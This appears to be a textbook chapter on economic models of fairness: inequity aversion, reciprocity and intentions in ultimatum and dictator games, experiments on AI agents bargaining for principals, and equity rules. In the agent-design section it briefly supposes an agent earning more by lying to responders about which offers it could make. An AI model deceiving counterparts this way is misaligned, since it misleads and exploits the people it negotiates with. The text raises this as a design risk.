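The dictator game is harder for the model to explain, because the recipient cannot refuse, so fear of refusal cannot push offers towards the middle. A dictator with a beta above one half should give half and everyone else should give nothing, so the 1999 distribution predicts that 40 per cent give half and 60 per cent give nothing. In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, only about 20 per cent of dictators gave half and about 20 per cent gave nothing, while most gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data clearly refute this prediction. To fix this, they let each extra dollar of advantage bother a person more than the last. If a dictator's utility falls by one sixteenth of the square of the gap, for instance, giving 3 dollars out of 10 leaves a gap of 4 and a utility of 7 − 1 = 6, more than any other gift. The resulting function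 is more complicated and easier to fit to any result.

The model is most successful at explaining competition. Fehr and Schmidt prove that when proposers compete for one responder, the winning offer rises to the whole sum for every combination of alphas and betas. No proposer can prevent an uneven result alone, so each gains by bidding slightly more than the others, which brings in some money and puts the winner ahead of the losing bidders. Similarly, when responders compete to accept one offer, a single responder with an alpha of 0 is enough to leave the proposer with everything. A group of five contains at least one such person with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent. In the last round of an experiment by Güth and two colleagues, 71 per cent of competing responders were prepared to accept nothing.

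Fehr and Schmidt also applied their distribution to public goods games. In a typical version, each of four players decides how much to put into a common pot, and each dollar in the pot pays 40 cents to every player. Contributing a dollar therefore costs a player 60 cents and brings the group $1.60. Across the studies in the paper, 73 per cent of players contributed nothing in the final round. When Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing the contributions, about 80 per cent contributed everything.

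In the model, nobody with a beta below 0.6 will contribute to this pot voluntarily, and one such player in a group of four is enough to stop the others from contributing. The chance that all four have a beta of 0.6 is 0.4⁴, or under 3 per cent. Punishment changes this, because a contributor with a high alpha will pay to reduce the earnings of a free rider who has earned more, and the threat persuades selfish players to contribute. One player with an alpha of 4 or two with an alpha of 1 can make the threat credible, if they also have a beta of 0.6. The paper calculates that 61 per cent of randomly drawn groups would meet these conditions, and describes this as roughly consistent with the experiment.

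### Comparing with the average, or helping the worst off

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival model in 2000. In it, a person cares about their own money and about their share of the group's total:

Uᵢ = v(xᵢ, xᵢ / (x₁ + … + xₙ))

For any given amount of money, the function v is highest when a person's share is 1/n. If nobody receives anything, everyone's share counts as 1/n, so refusing a low offer restores equality, as it does in the Fehr-Schmidt model. The two models behave similarly with two players but differ with more, because a person in the Bolton-Ockenfels model does not care how the others divide the remainder.

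Fehr and Schmidt think the Bolton-Ockenfels model is wrong to ignore how earnings are divided among the other players. If three players contribute to a common pot and one does not, each contributor ends up with less than the average. A contributor could improve their share by reducing anyone's earnings, so the model gives no reason to punish the free rider in particular, but players mostly punish free riders. Fehr and Schmidt also object that the model attaches no penalty to tiny departures from equality. Dictators who want more money should therefore always keep a little more than half, yet many give exactly half.

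Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) proposed that people want to help the worst-off person and to increase the total. The basic version of their function is

Uᵢ = (1 − λ)xᵢ + λ[δ × min(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1 − δ)(x₁ + … + xₙ)]

The weight λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how much a person cares about the group relative to their own money. The weight δ (delta) divides that concern between the lowest payoff and the total. Someone with these preferences would never refuse a positive offer in the ultimatum game, because refusing reduces their own payoff, the lowest payoff and the total. To explain refusals, Charness and Rabin needed to add a term for reciprocity, which lets people withdraw their goodwill from someone who has behaved badly.

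A choice between three divisions separates the models. Suppose someone receives 6 dollars whatever they choose and decides only what a richer and a poorer person get:

| Option | Richer person | Chooser | Poorer person | Total | Model that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 4 | 22 | Charness-Rabin |
| B | 11 | 6 | 1 | 18 | Bolton-Ockenfels |
| C | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | Fehr-Schmidt |

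Option A has both the highest minimum and the highest total, so it is the best choice for any delta. Option B gives the chooser exactly a third of the total, which is all that matters in the Bolton-Ockenfels model, even though the poorest person gets only 1 dollar. Option C has the smallest gaps between the chooser and the others. With an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3, its Fehr-Schmidt utility is 5.25, compared with 3.90 for A and 3.75 for B. A Fehr-Schmidt chooser would therefore pick C over A, making the poorer person 1 dollar worse off to take 5 dollars from the richer one.

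In some treatments of a 2004 experiment by Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel, a student with a fixed middle payoff chose among three ways of dividing money between a richer and a poorer person. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicted choices better than the Bolton-Ockenfels model, but Engelmann and Strobel thought this was because the Fehr-Schmidt model often favoured the option that was best for the poorest person. A combination of self-interest, concern for the total payoff and concern for the worst off accounted for most of the choices.

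Fehr, Schmidt and Michael Naef replied in 2006 that Engelmann and Strobel had recruited students of economics and business, who learn early that efficiency is desirable. In their own experiments, people from other backgrounds cared much less about the group's total and more about equality. Concern for efficiency therefore varies between groups of people, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single function for everybody. In *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), Fehr and Schmidt accepted that raising the total was among several motives their function leaves out.

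### Estimates of alpha and beta

Many researchers have since estimated the two weights, alpha and beta, from people's choices. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, averaged 289 estimates from 40 articles, counting the more precise ones more heavily. The average alpha was 0.467, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 0.30 and 0.64. The average beta was 0.331, with a 95 per cent range of 0.27 to 0.40.

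A person with an alpha of 0.467 would accept no share below 24 per cent. In the linear model, a dictator with a beta of 0.331 would keep everything, because the beta is below one half. Real dictators give away 28 per cent on average, which is another sign that these figures don't describe a single typical person. The 1999 distribution had nearly the same average beta, 0.315, but its average alpha was 0.85, well above the upper end of the newer range. Almost half of that average came from the tenth of people with an alpha of 4.

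Many estimates also violate the model's restrictions on the weights. About 40 per cent of the alpha estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected were zero or negative. A negative alpha means that someone who is behind would rather see the richer person gain than lose. Alpha exceeded beta in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, although the model assumes that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. The correlation between the two weights across the estimates was only 0.04.

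Estimates of alpha depend heavily on how it is measured. In games where another player's actions affected the payoffs, the unweighted average was 0.63. When people simply chose between divisions, it was 0.12, and the median was slightly below zero. Nunnari and Pozzi think that in games, alpha measures both dislike of inequality and reciprocity. A researcher who fits the function to an angry refusal will record the anger as a high alpha. Beta, by contrast, was higher in plain choices (0.31) than in games (0.11).

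Published averages may not be typical of individuals. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) measured each participant's weights with an ultimatum game and a modified dictator game, and found averages of 1.18 for alpha and 0.47 for beta. One estimate by Adrian Bruhin, Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) divides people into three types. About 12 per cent disliked being behind, with an alpha of 0.44, while the other two types had slightly negative alphas of −0.16 and −0.07. The average for the whole sample was −0.04, which fits neither the 12 per cent who would pay to make a richer person worse off nor the rest, who would pay a little to help one.

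Blanco and colleagues also measured people's weights in one game and used them to predict what the same people would do in another, a test Fehr and Schmidt had recommended in 1999. The predictions were fairly good for the group and less good for individuals. A function can therefore give roughly the right proportion of cooperators without identifying who they are.

### The dispute over the 1999 distribution

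Shaked (2005) attacked the arguments of two Fehr-Schmidt papers in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, a pamphlet he emailed to several hundred game theorists. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study of why the field should raise its standards. They objected mainly to the claim that a distribution taken from the ultimatum game also explains behaviour in four other games: the two competitive markets and the public goods game with and without punishment.

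Part of their complaint was that ultimatum data cannot identify a single distribution. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never claimed it could. They had picked a distribution consistent with the data and called the exercise a rather crude first test. The wording of the 1999 paper supports this, but the problem remains. Anyone with a beta above 0.5 offers an even split in the ultimatum game, so 0.55 would have fitted the offers as well as 0.6. But in the public goods game with punishment, a player needs a beta of at least 0.6 to count as a willing contributor. If the most generous 40 per cent had a beta of 0.55, the predicted share of groups meeting the conditions would fall from 61 per cent to zero.

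That 61 per cent also depends on assuming that the people with the highest alphas have the highest betas. Fehr and Schmidt made this assumption to simplify the calculation and admitted that it was not fully realistic. If the two weights varied independently, as the near-zero correlation in the later estimates suggests, only about 24 per cent of groups would meet the conditions.

Binmore and Shaked also objected to the choice of punishment data. The experiment had one treatment in which groups stayed together and another in which they changed each round, and the high rate of cooperation came from the stable groups. Fehr and Schmidt replied that lower contributions among strangers would not contradict the model, since a group with enough willing punishers can settle on any level of contribution from nothing to everything. But if the model is compatible with every level, it does little to explain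 why 80 per cent contributed everything. To explain this, Fehr and Schmidt had argued in 1999 that players would naturally settle on full contribution. That is a reasonable guess about how people coordinate, but it doesn't follow from their dislike of inequality.

The critics also accused the pair of feeling free to "change the parameters of their model" when new data came along. In three later papers on employment contracts, Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors had assumed that 60 per cent of people are selfish and that the other 40 per cent have an alpha of 2 and a beta of 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt explained that they had used these numbers in all three papers and had simplified because solving the contract games with four types of people is very tedious. The simplification does change the prediction for the ultimatum game. A selfish proposer facing this population earns an average of 60 per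 cent of the sum either by offering almost nothing, which 60 per cent of people accept, or by offering 40 per cent, which everyone accepts. Under the original distribution, the same proposer clearly does best by offering a third.

The contract papers raised the question of what evidence would count against the model. In one experiment, employers could pay a generous wage in advance and hope for effort, or announce a bonus that they were free not to pay once the work was done. The model correctly predicted that bonuses would work better, and Fehr and Schmidt state that this prediction holds for any mix of fair and selfish people. Average effort was close to the prediction (5.2 against 5.4), but the average bonus was well above it (10.4 against 6.2). Many employers neither kept everything nor equalised payoffs, and some paid a bonus in one round and none in the next for the same effort.

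Binmore and Shaked held that the theory fails if the split between selfish and fair choices is not 60 to 40. Fehr and Schmidt replied that every theory of social behaviour would fail so strict a standard, and that a model can predict averages well while being wrong about many individuals. They are right that this standard is too strict, but the average bonus was two thirds higher than predicted, which is also a sizeable error.

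Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called the critique deeply flawed, and in the published version (2010) they pointed to a large body of experiments that support inequality aversion as a motive. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked maintained that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims. They also stressed that they regard social preferences as real. Their own explanation is that people bring social norms into the laboratory and the framing of an experiment triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt object that this approach can explain any result after the fact, because nobody has specified which norms exist or what triggers them. This objection is fair, but it doesn't support the 1999 percentages.

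Three of the four games provide little evidence about those percentages. Offers in the market with competing proposers are the same whatever the distribution, and Fehr and Schmidt quote their critics as accepting that the model does no worse than pure self-interest in both markets and in the public goods game without punishment. That is still an advance, because the same function also explains refusals in the ultimatum game, which pure self-interest cannot. The punishment game is the only one in which the distribution had to do better than self-interest, and it did so only with a beta of exactly 0.6.

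Nobody in the exchange disputed the derivations, so they still stand. A responder who dislikes being behind at a constant rate has a threshold of α/(1 + 2α), and competition removes the effect of that dislike whenever no single bidder can prevent an unequal result. The evidence also supports a positive average alpha and beta, which are 0.34 and 0.40 after Nunnari and Pozzi correct for possible journal bias towards significant results. The 1999 distribution is still useful only as a worked example. Predicting refusals in a particular group requires observing what that group refuses, ideally in the same kind of game, because an alpha from one setting may be several times too large or too small for another.

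## How the intentions and identity of the divider change what counts as fair

The same offer can seem acceptable or insulting depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher demonstrated this with four short ultimatum games in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). In every game the proposer could offer 8/2, meaning 8 units for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The alternative was 5/5 in the first game, 2/8 in the second and 10/0 in the third, while the fourth had no alternative. Forty-five responders stated in advance how they would answer each offer.

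When the proposer could have chosen a 5/5 split, 44 per cent of responders rejected 8/2. The rejection rate fell to 27 per cent when the alternative was 2/8, to 18 per cent when the proposer had no alternative, and to 9 per cent when the only alternative was for the proposer to keep everything.

A function of payoffs alone cannot produce this pattern. In all four games, accepting 8/2 leaves the proposer with 8 and the responder with 2, and refusing leaves both with nothing. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to the responder and refusing is worth 0. A responder should therefore refuse 8/2 in every game if their alpha is above one third, and accept it in every game otherwise. The Bolton-Ockenfels model has the same problem, because the responder's share is always one fifth. Fehr and Schmidt's later survey of the field, *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, accepts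 the point. It says that how a division came about should not matter to people who care only about final payoffs, and that experiments on the ultimatum game have refuted this.

Payoffs still matter. Some responders refused an 8/2 split even when the proposer could not have offered them more, which a dislike of inequality easily explains.

### How people judge kindness

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine another person dividing 10 Swiss francs with them and to rate each division from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). The researchers varied the options open to the divider. When the divider could choose any whole number of francs, an offer of 4 francs scored −23 and an offer of 5 scored +29, so ratings changed from unkind to kind at an equal split.

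The ratings of 8/2 follow the same order as the refusals in the 2003 experiment:

| What else the divider could choose | Responders who refused 8/2 | Students' average rating of 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| An even split | 44% | −70.6 |
| Only 2/8 | 27% | −47.7 |
| Nothing | 18% | −31.5 |
| Only something worse | 9% | −9.1 |

The options did not match perfectly, because the students' divider could also choose 2/8 in the first row, and the students considered 9/1 as well as 10/0 in the last. The ratings would be weak evidence on their own, since students lost nothing by giving them. But responders gave up 2 units each time they refused, which makes the agreement between the two columns more persuasive.

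People seem to blame a divider less for refusing to be generous than for refusing to be equal. Someone who picks 8/2 over 2/8 has refused to take the smaller share, and Falk and Fischbacher think most people find that understandable. Credit for generosity also depends on the alternatives. An offer of 8 francs scored +62 when the divider could have offered any amount, but only +41 when they could not have offered less.

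### Rabin's model of kindness

Matthew Rabin published the first formal model of this kind in 1993. He built on psychological game theory, in which a player's utility can depend on beliefs as well as outcomes. In his model, people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. How kind an act is depends on what else the person doing it could have done.

Suppose Mara and Joel, the two workers from the bonus example, each decide whether to help the other with a small task. Neither knows what the other will do. If both help, each gains 80 cents. If only one helps, the helper gains nothing and the other gains $1.20. If neither helps, each gains 20 cents. A selfish person never helps, because not helping pays more whatever the other does. In Rabin's model, Mara's choice can depend on whether she expects Joel to help.

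1. Mara works out what she can do for Joel. If she helps, he gets 80 cents, and if she doesn't, he gets nothing.
2. The midpoint between the best and worst of these results, 40 cents, is the fair benchmark. (Rabin leaves out of this midpoint any result that another option would improve for one player without hurting the other.)
3. Mara's kindness is the amount Joel gets minus the benchmark, divided by the distance between his best and worst possible results. Helping scores (80 − 40)/80 = 1/2, and not helping scores (0 − 40)/80 = −1/2.
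4. She judges Joel's kindness in the same way, from what she thinks he expects of her. If she believes he expects her to help and he helps too, his kindness is also 1/2.
5. Her utility is her money plus Joel's kindness multiplied by (1 + her own kindness).

In symbols, with m for money and k for kindness, the last step is

U(Mara) = m(Mara) + k(Joel) × [1 + k(Mara)]

Helping is worth 0.80 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.55 to Mara, and not helping is worth 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.45. So she helps, and Joel helps for the same reason. Rabin calls this outcome a fairness equilibrium, meaning that everyone's beliefs are correct and nobody would gain by acting differently.

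Mutual refusal is also a fairness equilibrium. If each expects the other not to help, both kindness scores are −0.5. Not helping is then worth 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05, and helping is worth 0 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.75. The model does not determine which of the two equilibria will occur.

Now suppose the manager orders Joel to help. His action and all the payoffs are the same as before, but kindness in the model depends on what else he could have done. He had no alternative, so his kindness is zero. Mara compares 80 cents with $1.20 and does not help.

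The size of the stakes also matters. If every payoff is ten times larger, helping is worth 8.75 and not helping 12.25, so Mara stops helping even when Joel chooses freely. It seems right that people become less willing to reward kindness when doing so costs more. But kindness is a pure number, so the prediction also changes if the same payoffs are recorded in cents rather than dollars. Anyone applying the model must first decide how much money a unit of kindness is worth.

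### What later models added

Rabin's model has two limitations in the ultimatum game. First, it assumes that players choose at the same time, whereas a responder sees the offer before answering. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the approach in 2004 to games in which players take turns and revise their beliefs as they play. Second, the model predicts that people neither reward nor punish an unintended act, yet 18 per cent of responders refused an 8/2 offer from a proposer who had no alternative.

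Falk and Fischbacher addressed the second limitation by multiplying an outcome by an intention:

kindness = ϑ × (what I get − what you get)

The intention factor ϑ is 1 when the other person clearly meant the result and smaller when they did not, though it can stay above zero. If a proposer chooses 8/2 when 5/5 was available, the offer has a kindness of 1 × (2 − 8) = −6. If ϑ is 0.4 when the proposer has no alternative, the same offer has a kindness of −2.4. The students' ratings suggest a similar figure, since they rated 8/2 without an alternative 31.5/71.9 = 0.44 times as unkind as 8/2 with a full set of options.

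A different group of models treats an offer as evidence about a person's character. In David Levine's model from 1998, each player has an altruism score *a* between −1 and 1, and the weight a player puts on the other's money is

(own *a* + λ × the other's *a*) / (1 + λ)

where λ (lambda) measures how much the other's character matters. Take a responder with a score of −0.1 and a lambda of 0.5. If this person thinks the proposer has a score of −0.6, the weight is −0.4/1.5 = −0.27. Accepting 8/2 is then worth 2 − 0.27 × 8 = −0.13, so the responder refuses. If they think the proposer's score is 0, the weight is only −0.07 and accepting is worth about 1.5. A proposer who picks 8/2 over 5/5 gives the responder a reason to believe the first. A proposer with no alternative reveals nothing.

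Fehr and Schmidt note that Levine's model can fit data from several games but cannot explain why dictators give anything, since nobody in it values another person's dollar as much as their own. They also warn that this kind of model is considerably more complex than one based on payoffs. Every move becomes a signal, and players can settle on many different sets of beliefs about one another, which makes it harder to compute an offer.

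### Offers from chance devices and computers

If responders refuse low offers partly because someone intended them, they should be more willing to accept low offers that no one intended. Sally Blount tested this in 1995 by asking responders for the smallest part of $10 they would accept. She told them that the division came from the other player (who stood to gain from it), an uninvolved third person or a chance device. The average minimum was $2.91 for the other player, $2.08 for the third person and $1.20 for the chance device.

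Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing theories of fairness*, compared chosen and random moves in a game where the second player could reward or punish the first. As Falk and Fischbacher describe the results, second players responded strongly to deliberate moves and significantly less to random ones, though some still punished unfavorable random moves and rewarded favorable ones. Falk and Fischbacher cite Gary Bolton and James Cox among those who disagree that intentions matter this much.

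Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) put 19 people in a brain scanner and showed them divisions of 10 dollars, some apparently proposed by people and some by a computer. The participants refused about half the offers of 1 or 2 dollars that seemed to come from people, and clearly fewer of the same offers when they came from the computer. Low offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with disgust, than low offers from the computer. Sanfey's team argued that a computer's low offer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions.

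Brain scans show a similar difference when people are treated well. Fehr and Schmidt describe a study by James Rilling and colleagues in which people showed more activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, when they cooperated successfully with a person than with a computer, even though they earned the same money in both cases.

Blount's comparison isolates intention better than Sanfey's does. When a chance device divides the money in Blount's study, another person still receives the rest, so the inequality is the same as when a person divides it. Nobody receives the rest when a computer makes the offer in Sanfey's, so accepting a low offer doesn't leave the responder behind anyone, and refusing it doesn't reduce anyone's advantage. People might therefore accept a computer's low offers even if they didn't care about intentions.

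More recent experiments with newer systems cast doubt on the idea that people tolerate low offers from machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reviews two from 2025. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues found that responders demanded more when a large language model made the offer than when a person did. Borthakur, Diep and Plaks found that people refused low offers from an AI system more often than low offers from a person, and refused high ones less often. People may now attribute intentions to a system that talks, or they may resent the person who uses it. Neither experiment shows which explanation is correct.

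### Agents that bargain for someone else

Many practical agents decide on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, so somebody does receive the rest of the money. In their 2016 paper *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch asked whether people treat such an agent like the person it represents.

They had 194 Americans act as proposers, each with 20 lottery tickets to divide in an ultimatum game and another 20 in an impunity game, where a refusal costs the proposer nothing. Half the participants believed that their counterpart was a person, and half that it was a computer agent deciding for a person. Some made the offer themselves, while others programmed an agent to make it. (The counterpart was in fact always the same computer script.)

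Participants offered an average of 7.13 tickets to people and 6.29 to agents representing people. They also offered more when they acted through their own agent (7.09) than when they acted directly (6.33). Both differences were statistically significant but small, at about 4 per cent of the tickets, and both appeared whether or not a refusal could hurt the proposer. The power to hurt the proposer by refusing had a much larger effect. Offers averaged 8.27 tickets in the ultimatum game, where responders had this power, and 5.15 in the impunity game, where they did not.

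De Melo and colleagues attribute the lower offers to social distance, because using an agent makes the other person seem more distant. They attribute the higher offers to reputation, since people may see an agent as a lasting representative of their values that will meet many others. The reputation argument is not very convincing for this experiment because the participants were anonymous and each agent made a single offer in each game.

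The same three researchers tested another explanation, advance planning, the following year in *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*. Someone who programs an agent has to decide in advance how it should respond to every possible offer. Participants do much the same under the strategy method, which raises refusals by about 13 percentage points in the experiments Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled. If advance planning is the cause, instructing a human representative should have the same effect as programming a computer.

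In this experiment, 145 responders each received an offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Those who answered directly accepted 53 per cent of the offers, compared with 37 per cent for those who programmed an agent and 38 per cent for those who gave instructions to another person. Using a machine instead of a person as the representative therefore made no visible difference. The drop of about 16 percentage points is close to the effect of the strategy method, so advance planning is a plausible cause. But the experiment had no group that decided in advance and then acted for itself, so acting through any representative could also have caused the drop.

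De Melo and colleagues' description of the extra refusals as increased fairness is too generous for some of them. Across all the conditions, 35 per cent of responders refused in the impunity game. Refusing 2 tickets in that game leaves the proposer with 18 and the responder with none, which widens the gap from 16 tickets to 18 without punishing the proposer. These responders may have wanted to express disapproval or avoid taking part in an unfair deal, but neither the payoff functions nor a model of punishment explains their refusals.

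### Measuring which conduct people find appropriate

People asked directly whether they hold machines to a different standard may give answers that make them look good. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) introduced a method that pays for accurate answers. Each participant reads about a situation and rates every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants earn extra money if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating among the other participants, so they have a reason to report what they think most people believe, even if they privately disagree.

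Researchers convert the answers to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and average them. They usually treat the highest-rated action as the norm. Niszczota and Antoniou show how a norm can enter a utility function, in a simplified form that they take from earlier work by Fehr and Ivo Schurtenberger. Applied to a dictator who has 10 dollars and gives *s*, with a norm of *n*, it becomes

U = (10 − *s*) − γ(*n* − *s*)² when *s* is below *n*

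where γ (gamma) measures how much the person minds breaking the norm. At or above the norm, only the money counts.

With a norm of 5 and a gamma of 0.25, gifts of up to half have the same utility as in the squared version of inequity aversion, under which the dictator does best by giving 3 dollars. So gifts in an ordinary dictator game cannot show whether a person dislikes inequality or follows a norm of equal sharing. The two explanations predict different gifts when the norm changes and the payoffs don't. Krupka and Weber found that the norms they measured helped predict how giving changes between versions of the dictator game, while people's willingness to pay to follow a norm stayed fairly constant.

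The method measures what people believe others think, so it can miss a large minority view or record a mistaken belief that nearly everyone holds. It also provides little evidence of how much anyone would pay to enforce the norm.

### Norms for language models that divide money

Niszczota and Antoniou applied this method to language models acting for people, in two experiments with 2,658 participants in all. In the first, 1,153 people in Britain rated the eleven ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. One group read about a human dictator, and the other about a person who had delegated the decision to a language model.

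Both groups rated an even split highest, so the norm in Krupka and Weber's sense did not change. But people rated eight of the eleven divisions as less appropriate when the language model made them. The average rating was 0.10 lower when the recipient got nothing, 0.21 lower for £4, 0.20 lower for an even split and 0.12 lower for £6. These are modest differences on a scale from −1 to 1. For gifts of £8 or more, the differences were not significant in the main tests.

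The paper concludes that people expect a machine to make higher, more equitable offers. But participants also rated an equal split as less appropriate when it came from a machine, and the drop was almost as large as for an offer of £4 and larger than for an offer of nothing. A demand for greater generosity cannot easily explain this, because the equal split was still the best-rated division. A simpler explanation is that many participants disliked the delegation itself. The drop for the most selfish divisions may be smaller only because people already rated them so low that there was little room to go lower.

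The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it is to refuse offers in an ultimatum game. They rated refusals by a language model answering for the responder about as appropriate as a person's. Contrary to the experiment's hypothesis, participants apparently did not mind a machine turning down a bad offer on somebody's behalf.

Overall, people found it more appropriate for a human responder to refuse an offer from a language model than one from a human. The difference came from offers above half. For offers of 6 to 10 out of 10, they rated refusal 0.12 to 0.17 higher when the proposer was a model, while for low offers there was no significant difference. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people saw these high offers as unfair to the person the model represents. But refusing makes that person worse off, since turning down 8 out of 10 leaves them with nothing instead of 2.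 The participants may instead have thought it wrong to profit from what looked like a machine's mistake.

These ratings also differ from behaviour in the experiments of Borthakur and colleagues, where people refused low offers from machines more often and high ones less often. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that they measured norms in a single game, whereas the earlier study measured behaviour over repeated games. Someone could think that refusing a low offer is equally appropriate whether a person or a machine makes it, and still be angrier at the machine.

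### Who gets the blame

It is still unclear whether people disapprove of the machine or of the person who delegated to it. Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people's dislike of an ungenerous machine does not lead them to punish the delegator, because people did not find it more appropriate to refuse a machine's low offers. But they asked participants to rate actions, not to say whom they blamed. In the dictator experiment, participants knew that a person had handed over the decision, so a low rating could reflect disapproval of the division, of the use of a machine to choose it, or of both.

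A language model has no money to lose, so the principal it represents bears the loss. If the model's offer is refused, the principal loses the proposer's share. The principal also loses when people make lower offers to agents. De Melo and colleagues observed that participants gave agents about 12 per cent fewer tickets than they gave people, even though the tickets were supposed to go to the agents' principals.

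The reciprocity models suggest how blame might be divided, because they assign kindness to whoever had a choice. If a principal tells an agent never to offer more than 2 units out of 10, the agent's 8/2 split is evidence mainly of the principal's intentions. If the principal gave no instructions, the responder could blame the principal only for using the agent. Testing this would require telling responders what the principal had ordered and letting them punish the principal and the agent's developer separately, which none of the experiments here did.

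### Consequences for the design of an agent

Refusal rates measured with one set of possible offers can lead a designer to choose the wrong offer when the set changes. Suppose an agent keeps 8 units if the responder accepts 8/2, and everyone accepts 5/5. At the refusal rates from the 2003 experiment, offering 8/2 when 5/5 was available earns an average of 8 × 0.56 = 4.48 units, less than the 5 units from an even split. If the only alternative was 10/0, offering 8/2 earns 8 × 0.91 = 7.28. A program that receives only the two payoffs cannot distinguish these cases, so it also needs information about which other offers the responder believes were possible.

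By the same figures, an agent could earn more by being dishonest. If it could offer 5/5 but convinced responders that 8/2 was its only option, they would refuse its 8/2 offer 18 per cent of the time instead of 44, and it would earn 6.56 units on average instead of 4.48. A designer can therefore use an accurate model of how people judge intentions to exploit those judgements as well as to respect them, so a rule against misrepresenting the agent's options has to come from outside the model.

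The designer also has to decide whose responses to measure. The thresholds Blount found for offers from a chance device would probably be too low for a language model that bargains for a company, and the refusals in Sanfey's experiment came from people who faced a computer that represented no one. The best available guide is an experiment with the same kind of agent in the same role, in which responders know whom it represents. Even then, people's instructions to an agent may not match what they would do in person, as the 2017 experiment showed. People can also behave differently when they know they are training an agent.

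## Dividing by contribution, claim and need

An equal split is the natural standard for a windfall, but when someone has worked for the money, has lent it or urgently needs it, people may defend an unequal division as the fair one. It is then difficult to work out how unequal the division should be.

### The equity rule

The sociologist George Homans gave an answer in 1961, which Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, treats as the basic rule of the subject. If P₁ and P₂ measure how two people compare in some relevant respect, and R₁ and R₂ are their rewards, justice requires that P₁/P₂ = R₁/R₂. In 1965 the psychologist J. Stacy Adams expressed the idea in terms of what people put into an exchange and what they get out of it:

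outcome(A) / input(A) = outcome(B) / input(B)

The economist Reinhard Selten extended this to any number of people in 1978 and called it the equity principle. Each person i has a positive weight wᵢ, and the rewards must satisfy r₁/w₁ = r₂/w₂ = … = rₙ/wₙ. Selten left open what the weights measure. If they are all the same, the result is an equal split, so equality is a special case of equity. For a fixed total E, each person's share is

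rᵢ = E × wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

In the bonus example, this gives Mara $450 for her 30 hours and Joel $150 for his 10. The arithmetic works because the hours are positive, measured in the same unit, and the only thing that counts.

Now suppose experience counts too, and Mara has 2 years and Joel has 8. Adding years to hours gives Mara 32 points and Joel 18, so she gets 384 dollars. If the manager records experience in months, she has 54 points and he has 106, and her share falls to about 203 dollars. Multiplying the two inputs removes the effect of the unit and gives her about 257 dollars, but a newcomer with no experience would then get nothing, however many hours they worked. The manager could also average Mara's share of the hours (75 per cent) and her share of the experience (20 per cent), which gives her 285 dollars. The equity rule provides no reason to prefer one of these methods.

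Some inputs have no common unit. If Mara supplies labour and Joel lends his van, the manager needs an exchange rate between an hour of work and a day's use of the van. Market prices would provide one, but any unfairness in them would carry over into the division. Performance scores pose a different problem because their starting point is often arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, a worker who scores 4 seems to deserve twice as much as one who scores 2. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same workers score 3 and 1, and the better one seems to deserve three times as much.

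The ratio of outcome to input is undefined for someone whose input is zero. The formula for shares gives this person nothing, which seems right for a partner who stayed away by choice but harsh for one who was ill. The formula cannot be used if nobody has contributed anything, as in an ordinary dictator game.

Negative inputs cause worse problems. Suppose Joel damages the work and the manager sets his input at −10 hours. The total input is then 20 hours, so Mara receives 900 dollars and Joel has to pay 300. That may be defensible as compensation. But if his input is −40, the total is −10, and under the formula Mara has to pay 1,800 dollars and Joel receives 2,400. Adams's equation still holds, because both ratios are −60 dollars an hour.

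### The accountability principle

Equity theory does not specify which inputs should count. In *A Positive Theory of Economic Fairness*, Konow (1996) suggested a general answer called the accountability principle. Under this principle, a person's fair share varies in proportion to the relevant things they can influence, such as effort, but not with things they cannot reasonably influence, such as a physical handicap. His evidence came from interviews and questionnaires in which respondents had no money at stake.

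In *Fair Shares*, Konow (2000) tested the principle with real money. Pairs of participants in separate rooms stuffed fund-raising letters into envelopes, and each letter added money to the pair's joint account. In one version, everyone had five minutes and earned 50 cents a letter, so one member of a pair could earn more only by finishing more letters. In the other, everyone finished ten letters, but Konow arbitrarily credited one member with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents.

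Under the accountability principle, a participant's fair share of the joint earnings is proportional to the number of letters they finish. If both earn 50 cents a letter, and one finishes 12 letters and the other 8, the first should get 6 of the 10 dollars and the second 4. If both finish 10 letters, but one earns 70 cents a letter and the other 30, each should get 5 dollars, even though one of them earned 7.

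Konow first paid outsiders a fixed fee to divide the money. When only the rate per letter differed, 87.5 per cent of them split the total evenly. When the number of letters differed, 46 per cent divided exactly in proportion to it, and the others' departures from proportion nearly cancelled out. Each version had only 24 outsiders, but their decisions fit the principle well.

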